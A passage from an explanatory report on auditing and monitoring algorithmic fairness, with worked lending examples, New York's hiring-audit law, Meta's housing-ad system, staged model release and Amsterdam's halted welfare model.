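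*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that adding a fairness constraint doesn't guarantee fairness if the lender calculates it only from approved applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues instead train the model to allow for the worst plausible outcomes among refused people. In a simulated lending service, the resulting model was closer to the one that full information would have produced. But to use this method, the lender needs to know how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants, and it can't learn that from approved loans alone.

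The most direct safeguard is to approve, at random, a few applicants the lender would otherwise refuse. The lender can already use these approvals to estimate its error rates. Using data from a lender that had approved some loans at random, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that the alternative, guessing how refused applicants would have repaid, improves a model only modestly. The lender should also let a drift alarm trigger work on a new version of the model, but never its release.

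### Retesting a model that changes

A new version has to pass every test the old one did, but the lender also wants to know whether it has narrowed the gap. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, show how this comparison can mislead even when both versions score the same fresh cases. Suppose the old model has no gap in true positive rates and the new one has a gap of 5 points. In a sample with 500 good payers from one group and 2,000 from the other, the old model shows a gap of about 2 points on average, because any chance difference counts as a gap whichever group it favours. The increase then looks like 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods leaves this error in place and makes the wrong answer look more certain. The lender can avoid the error by recording which group is ahead, so that chance differences in opposite directions cancel out.

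An audit's verdict also depends on how its 95% interval is calculated. In 2,000 simulated audits, switching from one standard method to another raised the number of correct verdicts from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Thirteen of the wrong verdicts were that updating had reduced the gap when it hadn't.

Updating may also narrow the gap between groups while harming one of them. In an employment example from US census data, regular updating made the gap in false positive rates 0.7 points smaller than the original model's, but the false positive rate for Black people was 0.6 points higher. When Ceross and Zhu weighted each record by the number of people it represented, updating widened the gap. The lender should therefore report each group's rates and state which population they describe.

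An outside auditor has a harder task, because an audit can take months and the company may replace the model in the meantime. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies what the auditor can still guarantee. The auditor sees a sample of the current model's decisions, and the company discloses the set of models it might switch to. In *weak auditing*, the auditor estimates the approval gap and finds one model in the set that keeps the gap the same, within a permitted error. In *strong auditing*, the auditor finds all such models, so the company can switch between them without changing the gap by more than that error.

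They prove that weak auditing is possible only if what they call the *SP dimension* is finite. This dimension measures how many different patterns of approval across the two groups the disclosed models can produce. The number of cases needed grows at least in proportion to the dimension divided by the square of the permitted error, so halving the error requires about four times as many cases. If the disclosed set contains models of unlimited flexibility, no number of cases is enough.

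For a finite set of models, they give a number of cases that is sufficient, up to a constant factor:

18 ÷ error² × ln(8 × number of models ÷ chance of failure)

With 1,000 possible models, an error of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 86,000 cases, or nearly nine months of the lender's applications. A million models would raise the number only to about 136,000, so most of the cases are needed for precision.

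The guarantee only preserves the existing gap, whatever its size, so a lender with a 13.5-point gap could switch between approved models and still have a 13.5-point gap. It does not cover models outside the disclosed set or a change in who applies. For example, the move to online applications would have widened the lender's gap even if the auditor had approved the model. In practice, a lender that controls its own model can simply retest each version. Whether the service may then resume is a separate decision.

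### Repairing past decisions

Fixing the model does not help applicants the lender has already refused. To help them, the lender first has to establish when the problem began, which may be months before the alarm.

If the cause was faulty data, the lender can often identify the people affected. It corrects the records, rescores the applications with the model version it used at the time, and contacts everyone whose decision changes. In the online example it can't do this, because it knows that about 90 more people in group B were refused each month but not which ones. It can instead invite everyone refused online since the shift to apply again with help from staff. With the figures above, that is 812 people a month from group B and 920 from group A.

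Choosing people by the fault that affected them, rather than by their group, is fairer to group A and doesn't require group data, which the lender may already have deleted. The lender would still need the old applications and model versions, which is another reason to keep logs for longer than six months.

A useful offer includes a new decision on the terms available at the time, a correction to any credit record that the refusal affected, and compensation for people who took a more expensive loan elsewhere. Because of the same fault, some people may have received loans they can't afford. The lender should offer them easier terms and not demand immediate repayment.

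Legal settlements may also require changes to future decisions, and Liu cites two American examples. Under a 2024 settlement, the tenant-screening company SafeRent must have a third party validate any new screening score before using it. Under a 2022 settlement, Meta had to report its results against numerical targets to an independent reviewer every four months.

The lender should also track who takes up its offer. People who have borrowed elsewhere or no longer trust the lender may ignore a letter, so a low response rate is a reason to phone them or work with a local advice service before closing the case.

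## What independent audits have found

The lender itself designs, runs and grades nearly all the checks described so far. Outsiders have looked closely at such checks in two American cases: the bias audits New York City requires for hiring tools, and Meta's system for evening out who sees housing advertisements.

### New York City's hiring audits

In New York City, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias in the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

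The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. This is the disparate impact ratio, with the most-selected group as the comparison. For a tool that only scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing its result even if the ratio is very low.

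For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the public pages of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They searched in autumn 2023 as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The 18 audits published among 391 employers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders can't check. If only 18 of the employers used covered tools, all of them may have published their audits, but if 300 did, only 6% published. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

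They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. By September 2024, a public tracker listed 25 companies that had posted reports, two of which had since removed them (Columbia News Service, *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024).

Employers' discretion also makes the published results hard to interpret. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8, the four-fifths mark. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but 377 out of 386 is 98%.) Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. An employer may find it safer not to post, because the fine is at most $1,500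 a day for each violation, while a low ratio could help someone win a lawsuit. One employer in the study had withdrawn a report with ratios below 0.8 and did not reply to the researchers.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits from 44 reports, all that the researchers could find up to November 2024. They had no access to the tools or the applicants' records. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because an audit can contain many ratios and is included in the 53% if even one is low.

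Missing data was the bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.9, and another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced 45 of 140 women, or 32%, and the ratio is 0.64. If they were all women and it advanced them, the ratio is 1.21.

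Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published ratios and found that 70% of them could really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they divided these applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the DCWP's enforcement. The comptroller's staff had better access than the researchers and were able to interview officials, examine the agency's files and make test calls. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the DCWP. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem,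 while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a way to find violations without complaints, to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had identified, or to study why so few people complain. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, since applicants often can't tell that a tool has scored them. The article appeared on the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

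The agency has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October 2026 the commissioner set out a city strategy for AI that stressed enforcing existing laws. More investigations would help establish which employers the law covers, but would not fill in applicants' missing data.

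### Meta's housing advertisements

An advertiser on Meta's platforms chooses a target audience, and Meta's software decides who in that audience sees the ad. Under its 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing ads, Meta built the *Variance Reduction System*. The system compares two figures for each group. One is the group's share of all the ads that Meta showed to the target audience in the past 30 days. The other is its share of *impressions*, the number of times Meta showed this particular ad. The settlement's "variance", which differs from the statistical term, is:

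variance = ½ × sum over groups of |expected share − actual share|

If the expected shares are 50% men and 50% women, and the actual shares are 40% and 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Meta's system then raises or lowers the ad's auction bids to bring the actual shares closer to the expected ones. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance must be at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of ads and by race for 81%. Meta estimates race from surnames and addresses, using a method called BISG.

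*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the limited access of the settlement's official reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Meta proposed and pays the firm, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse the impressions for each housing ad by group, and Guidehouse recalculates the variances and checks them against the targets. This would reveal an arithmetic error, but the firm sees no internal data and runs no test ads, so it can do little to check whether Meta's counts are right.

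Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system using only tools available to any advertiser. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to turn the system on. The ads were for other things, such as hair products and golf, because Meta requires the label on real housing ads. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget, with an audience drawn from North Carolina voter records. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of the 18 pairs that tested sex, the variance was below 5% even without the system.

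The audit's results are good evidence that Meta's system changes who sees an ad, but weaker evidence that it reaches the right mix of viewers. The researchers couldn't see Meta's expected shares, so they estimated them from the average results of the ads with the system on, which made those ads likely to look close to the estimated shares.

On average, ads with the system on also reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups compared saw less of it. The variance had fallen partly because the better-served group lost access, with no gain for the other group.

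The settlement permits this because its measure includes only shares of impressions. If Meta showed a housing ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the shares would be equal and the variance could be zero, although only one woman would have seen the ad. The targets also count every ad equally, however many impressions it gets, so Meta could meet the 81% target for race while ignoring the largest 19% of ads. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. Imana and colleagues assume that housing ads vary in size similarly, and they don't show that Meta neglects the large ones.

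Fewer viewers and higher costs are avoidable. When the researchers split the $20 equally among four campaigns, one for each combination of two races and two sexes, the ads usually reached more people in every group than with Meta's system. Ordinary advertisers often don't know their audience's race, so Meta would probably have to split the budget for them.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. The hair-product ad's viewers were 60–65% Black with no label, 55–60% with a job or credit label, and 43–44% with a housing label. The voluntary version therefore had much less effect, at least on this one ad. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the study.

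### Job advertisements in Europe

The campaign group Global Witness tested job ads on Facebook that did not target either sex. Napolitano reports that in France, Facebook showed the ads for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and the ads for mechanics to women 6% of the time. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job ads was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October.

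Meta rejected the French decision, arguing that its software aims ads at the people most interested in them, much as a sports brand would advertise in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. In this argument, Meta gives a reason for the difference but does not dispute its size. The argument is weak for job ads if the software learns from past clicks, because women who never see an ad for a mechanic's job can't click on it.

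### What happens inside organisations

There is less evidence about what teams do each day than about what they publish. Public code suggests that few teams log results by subgroup. One reason a team may not notice the lack of monitoring, according to Nirujan and colleagues, is that a model's predictions can get worse while the service keeps running normally, with no change in the processor and memory use that engineers already watch.

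Besides deadlines and competing priorities, lack of access is an obstacle. New York auditors told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed. Most employers rent their hiring tools, and typically neither the employer nor its auditor can see the supplier's training data or the model's inner workings.

Audit results may not reach the people who need them. Some US lenders, for example, keep bias analyses from their own modellers. New York requires publication, but students looking for audit reports there clicked through an average of 19 pages per search. None of the reports they found included enough explanation to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

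### What different kinds of access can establish

New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out. Those decisions largely determine what an audit can find.

| Access | Example | What the auditor can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and data | An auditor whom the lender invites in | Results for any group with enough cases, and often the cause of a gap | The organisation may choose which model and data to show |
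| Figures supplied by the organisation | Guidehouse's review of Meta | Whether the reported figures meet the agreed limits | The auditor can't check the figures against real events |
| Tests from outside | Imana and colleagues | How the live service handles test cases | Causes stay hidden, and samples are small |
| Published documents | Gerchick and colleagues | Whether reports are complete and consistent | Reports may be selective or wrong |

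Outside tests and audits with access to the model and data work best together. An outside test can reveal a gap that doesn't show up in the organisation's figures, and an auditor with access can then find the cause.

### How an organisation can mislead an auditor

A company can choose data that make its model look better. After the move to online applications, the lender's overall approval gap was 13.5 points, but the gap in its branches was 5. If the lender gave an auditor only its branch applications, every number in the audit would be correct, and the lender would appear to be well within its limit.

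New York's rules let an employer rely on data pooled from several companies that use the same tool, which may include few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, as 16% of the reports did. At least one audit used scores from a random-number generator. Random scores put about half of each large group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

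The company can also give the auditor a special version of the model. In the original month, for example, the lender could supply a copy with a lower cut-off for group B, which approves the 180 extra people needed to close the 9-point gap, while still using the unaltered model for its customers. The audit results would then not apply to real customers, however thoroughly the auditor tested the copy.

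To detect this, the auditor can choose past decisions at random and run the same applications through the copy. The two versions give different decisions on 180 of group B's 2,000 applications, or 9%. If the auditor checks 50 of group B's applications, the chance of finding no difference is 0.91⁵⁰, or about 1%. If the 50 applications are drawn from both groups, the chance is about 40%, so the auditor should sample each group separately.

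This check fails if the lender can alter its logs, so the auditor should compare some logged decisions with the letters that customers received. The auditor can also send unannounced test applications through the ordinary website where the law allows. Comparing hashes is quicker, but the auditor has to obtain the live model's hash directly instead of accepting one from the lender.

Gerchick and colleagues found employers and auditors posting new audits at the same web address as old ones, which erased the earlier results. They recommend a central public archive, a ban on overwriting, and a version number and data period in every report. For Meta, Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached instead of impressions, setting separate targets for small and large ads, and checking whether the ads that miss the limits are mostly large ones. They also suggest that test ads could strengthen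 the official review.

Who pays the auditor also matters. One New York auditor judged whether tools met various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Its clients may have had good tools or withheld bad results, or the auditor may have been reluctant to fail a paying customer. A regulator could remove the last possibility by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee charged to all employers that use such tools.

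## Deciding whether the model may serve customers

Audits, tests and monitors produce evidence about a model, but someone at the lender must still decide whether to use it on customers. "Safe to serve" is a judgement about one use, one population, one model version and one period. A model suitable for personal loan decisions may not be suitable for mortgages, or for the same personal loans after many more people start applying online. In its guidance on bank models, the Federal Reserve warns that even a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and recommends that banks consider further analysis before extending a model beyond its original use.

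### Conditions for service

| Condition | What the lender has to show | Whether it can be traded |
|---|---|---|
| Justified purpose | The use is lawful and worthwhile, and the people affected have had a chance to object | No |
| Requirements tied to harms | Each harm on the list has a measure or a human review | The exact limit can, above the legal minimum |
| Evidence for each affected group | Results by group, with their uncertainty | Yes, for a smaller or shorter release |
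| Working monitoring | A planted fault sets off an alarm, and its owner responds | The frequency can, but not the monitoring itself |
| Tested fallback | Staff have switched to it and coped with a full day's applications | No |
| Route of appeal | Someone who can change the decision reads every appeal | The speed can, but not the appeal itself |
| Person with power to refuse | A named person who gains nothing from an early release | No |

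Most of the absolute conditions are absolute because they let the lender notice a mistake and undo it. Without a fallback, for example, a lender that found a fault in its model would have to keep using it or stop making loans, even if the model had done well in testing. The condition on purpose is absolute because accuracy can't justify a use that should not exist.

The lender can launch the model with less evidence because it can limit how many people the model affects while it collects more. The lender's chief risk officer can refuse to let the model serve customers, and needs the independence and standing that effective challenge requires.

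### The lender's assurance case

Suppose the lender is deciding on the model's first release, and loan officers still handle every application. They approve 58% of group A and 45% of group B, a gap of 13 points, and about 12% of their loans to group B go bad. On the same applications, the model's approval gap is 9 points. That is within the 10-point limit, but the upper bound on the gap is about 11 points.

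An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it and the doubts about it. Engineers have long used assurance cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. Unlike a folder of test results, an assurance case shows which conclusion each result supports, so a critic can challenge one step at a time.

The lender's main claim is that this version is safe to use for deciding personal loans for the next eight months, for applicants like those of the past year. Five smaller claims support it.

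| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Group B can get ordinary credit | Approval gap of 9 points on 10,000 applications | The true gap could be about 11 |
| Reliable payers have the same chance | Estimated gap of 5 points in true positive rates | It could be nearly 8, and nobody knows how refused applicants would have repaid |
| The model does not lend people into trouble | Estimated default rate of 11.8% on group B's loans | Some of these people have never had a loan from the lender |
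| Staff would notice a change | The monitor caught a planted fault within a day | A smaller change could take weeks to detect |
| Staff could stop the model and repair the harm | Officers took back all applications for a day | They may lose practice once the model takes over |

The claim about lending people into trouble is the weakest. Each month, the model would approve 1,020 people in group B, and the officers approve 900. If 780 of these people are approved by both, the model would lend to 240 people whom the officers refuse, and the lender has no repayment records for applicants like them. Maghool and Ceravolo would call this a problem of *external validity*, which is how well a model's performance carries over beyond the conditions in which it was trained and tested.

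If 25% of those 240 people defaulted, and the other 780 defaulted at the expected 11.8%, the overall rate would be about 15%, above the lender's limit of 12%. Testing the model on more old applications would not settle this, so the lender has to make some of these loans to find out.

### Releasing the model in stages

In the first stage, the model scores every live application, but officers make their decisions without seeing the scores. This gives the lender a full month of evidence on the approval gap without affecting any customers. Because the model and the officers evaluate the same applicants, the lender can also compare their results directly and read the cases where they disagree.

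The model then decides a small random share of applications, and later decides larger shares. The lender sets the conditions for each stage before the first one begins.

| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen, for one month | Every absolute condition is met, and no test has proved a breach | The measured gap exceeds 12 points, or live data differ from the test data in a way nobody can explain |
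| 5% of applications, for one month | Staff have reviewed a sample of disagreements and found no systematic fault | A refusal letter gives a false reason, or an appeal gets no answer within ten days |
| 25%, for six months | Staff have corrected every fault found so far and repeated the tests | A monitor's alarm proves genuine, or ten risky loans go bad early |
| All applications | The upper bound on the gap is at most 10 points, and the other requirements are met | The model breaches any limit and the quick remedies fail |

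A 5% share includes only about 400 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The margin of error for the approval gap is about 11 points either way, so a measured gap of 9 points could reflect anything from no disadvantage for group B to a gap of 20 points. A release this small is unlikely to reveal unfairness, so finding no problems doesn't prove that the model is fair, although some companies treat it as proof.

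The lender can largely avoid this problem for the approval gap by letting the model continue to score the other 95% of applications without using those scores in decisions. It can't do the same for harms that arise only from real decisions. In the 5% stage, the model would refuse about 49 people in group B. If 2% of refusal letters were unusable, there would be a 37% chance that none of them received an unusable letter. Running the stage for longer is a safer way to get more evidence than giving the model a larger share of group B's applications, which would expose that group to more of the risk and could count as disparate treatment.

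The "risky loans" in the table are those to people in group B whom the officers would have refused. To identify them, officers keep recording what they would have decided, without seeing the model's output. The first three months of the 25% stage would produce about 180 such loans. If, as assumed before, a quarter of eventual defaults occur within three months, the lender should expect about five early defaults if the true default rate is 12%, and about 11 if it is 25%. Stopping at ten early defaults gives about a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 12%, and a 70% chance of detecting a true rate of 25%.

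### Refusal, limited release or more testing

The table compares the lender's options for group B.

| Option | Extra approvals a month compared with officers alone | Risky loans that fail if 25% default | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the model | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Test unseen for eight months | 0 | 0 | The approval gap, but not how the risky loans turn out |
| Release to 25% | 30 | 15 of 60 a month | Both, but repayment slowly |
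| Release to everyone | 120 | 60 of 240 a month | Both, and repayment sooner |

Refusing the model is not cautious if it leaves the decisions to officers, whose gap is 13 points. If the model's true gap is 11 points, it exceeds the limit by one point, or about 20 people in group B each month. The lender should hold its officers to the same limit, because a refused applicant gains nothing from knowing that a person made the decision.

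That comparison would make almost any model look acceptable if the existing process were bad. The lender might also be able to reduce the officers' gap more cheaply, for example by giving them clearer instructions on irregular income. And the extra approvals are a benefit only if the borrowers can repay, which the lender doesn't know.

The best decision is a limited release. The release gate records "Insufficient Information" instead of a pass, and the chief risk officer signs an exception for this version. The exception caps the version's share at 25% and expires after eight months. By then the lender will have nine months of scored applications, including those from the original test. If the true gap is 9 points, the upper bound has nearly an 80% chance of being at most 10. The lender should calculate the bound once, on the agreed date, rather than checking repeatedly and stopping at the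 first pass.

Each month, this choice leaves about 90 people in group B without a loan they would have been approved for under a full release. A chief risk officer who trusted the default estimates more could reasonably choose a larger share. In the meantime, engineers can look for a model with a smaller gap.

### Amsterdam's decision to stop

Amsterdam's welfare department faced a similar choice over Smart Check, a model that flagged benefit applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank records or visit people's homes, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, left out features such as sex and nationality, and chose a type of model that staff could interpret.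 The city also consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop, arguing that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Amsterdam defined fairness as wrongly flagging an equal share of each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results, using tests that the journalists designed and the city ran on its own data. In the first trial, which had no consequences for applicants, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Engineers reweighted the training data and almost eliminated the difference. But this also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, two groups that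 the city's own bias analysis did not compare.

The city then ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other people. The original model had been biased against men and non-Dutch applicants. The pilot also produced more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer.

The 22% difference may be partly chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women in the pilot, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. This would fit the city's statement on openresearch.amsterdam that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

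The accounts disagree about how well the model performed and how the pilot was designed. According to the city, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it was hardly more likely than caseworkers to identify applications worth investigating, and suggests that the cut-off was too low. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, but according to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed the same applications. If there was no parallel review, neither side can show how caseworkers would have treated the pilot's applicants.

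In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination. The council agreed the following April. The pilot's manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

No pilot could have provided certainty, and the city did not demand certainty from its caseworkers. When it stopped the model, it returned to their process, even though its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping the model was also a decision to use a process with its own biases. The better reason for stopping is that the pilot had not shown a clear enough benefit to justify the risk, and the people affected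 by the model had rejected its purpose. The case for stopping would have been stronger if the city had also begun to correct the caseworkers' bias, but by June 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on the subject.

### Approving changes in advance

The lender's approval covers one version of the model, but the lender plans to retrain it regularly. If every new version needed a full approval decision, staff would either stop improving the model or stop reading the paperwork. American medical-device regulation offers a compromise, the *predetermined change control plan*. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* explains that the manufacturer describes in the plan the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have.

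The FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in final form in August 2025. Once the agency has authorised a device with such a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application. Like other FDA guidance, it is not legally enforceable. An international forum of regulators has also finalised principles for adopting such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). For devices that use generative AI, the FDA (2026) was still seeking comments in August on evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards.

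The lender's plan could let engineers refit the model to newer cases using the same features, if each version passes every test on fresh applications. A new data source, a new type of model or a separate cut-off for any group would require a new decision. The plan should require engineers to compare each version with the one the chief risk officer originally approved, so that small increases in the gap can't add up unnoticed.

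A device manufacturer has to convince a regulator that its plan is sound. A bank that copies this system would approve its own plan, so it would lack one of the system's main protections. The bank should therefore have someone outside the development team try to find a harmful change that the plan would allow.

### Fixed limits and case-by-case judgement

The main argument for a fixed limit is that people set it before they know which model it will block. On the day of a release, the product team has a deadline and can explain away almost any result. A fixed limit also applies equally to all products, and software can enforce it. But a 10-point limit would allow a gap of 9.9 points and block one of 10.1, though the two are nearly the same for applicants. Nor does a fixed limit compare the model with the process it would replace.

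Case-by-case judgement can take account of the officers' 13-point gap, the size of the loans and how easily the lender could reverse a mistake. But each exception makes the next one easier to justify. There is also little agreed practice to guide such judgements. Researchers and policymakers still have to work out whether and when a change in fairness should pause a model, according to the clinical paper *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*.

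The lender can use fixed limits by default but let people override them, with stricter rules for releasing a model than for blocking one. Anyone with the power to refuse a model need only give a reason to block one that meets every limit. Releasing a model that has not met a limit requires a signed exception. If the lender grants a third exception to the same limit within a year, it should review the limit openly, because by then making exceptions has become its usual practice.

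### When the approval ends

An expiry date makes the lender review the model even if no alarm has gone off. The limited release lasts eight months because the risky loans take that long to produce useful evidence. For a full release, a year is a reasonable maximum, with a shorter period if the model or its applicants change quickly.

Some events should reopen the decision before then:

- the lender wants to use the model for a new product, region or type of customer
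- the mix of applicants changes sharply, as it did when group B moved online
- someone makes a change that the plan does not cover
- an alarm proves genuine, or the monitor stops working for more than a week
- a relevant law changes
- too few trained officers remain to run the fallback
- officers or customers report a pattern of decisions that makes no sense

Reports from officers and customers belong on the list because the people who use a model may notice that it is failing before a monitor detects it, as the clinical paper points out about hospital staff.

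If nobody renews the approval before it expires, the model should stop deciding applications. But returning every application to the officers could widen the gap for group B, so the review should begin two months before the expiry date. After a full release, officers should continue to decide a random 5% of applications. This keeps them in practice and gives the lender current decisions to compare with the model's.

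The lender has to update its public records to match its decision. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check marks the model as out of use since September 2023. Yet after an update in September 2025, the entry still listed the advantages the city had expected before the pilot, including more equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations.
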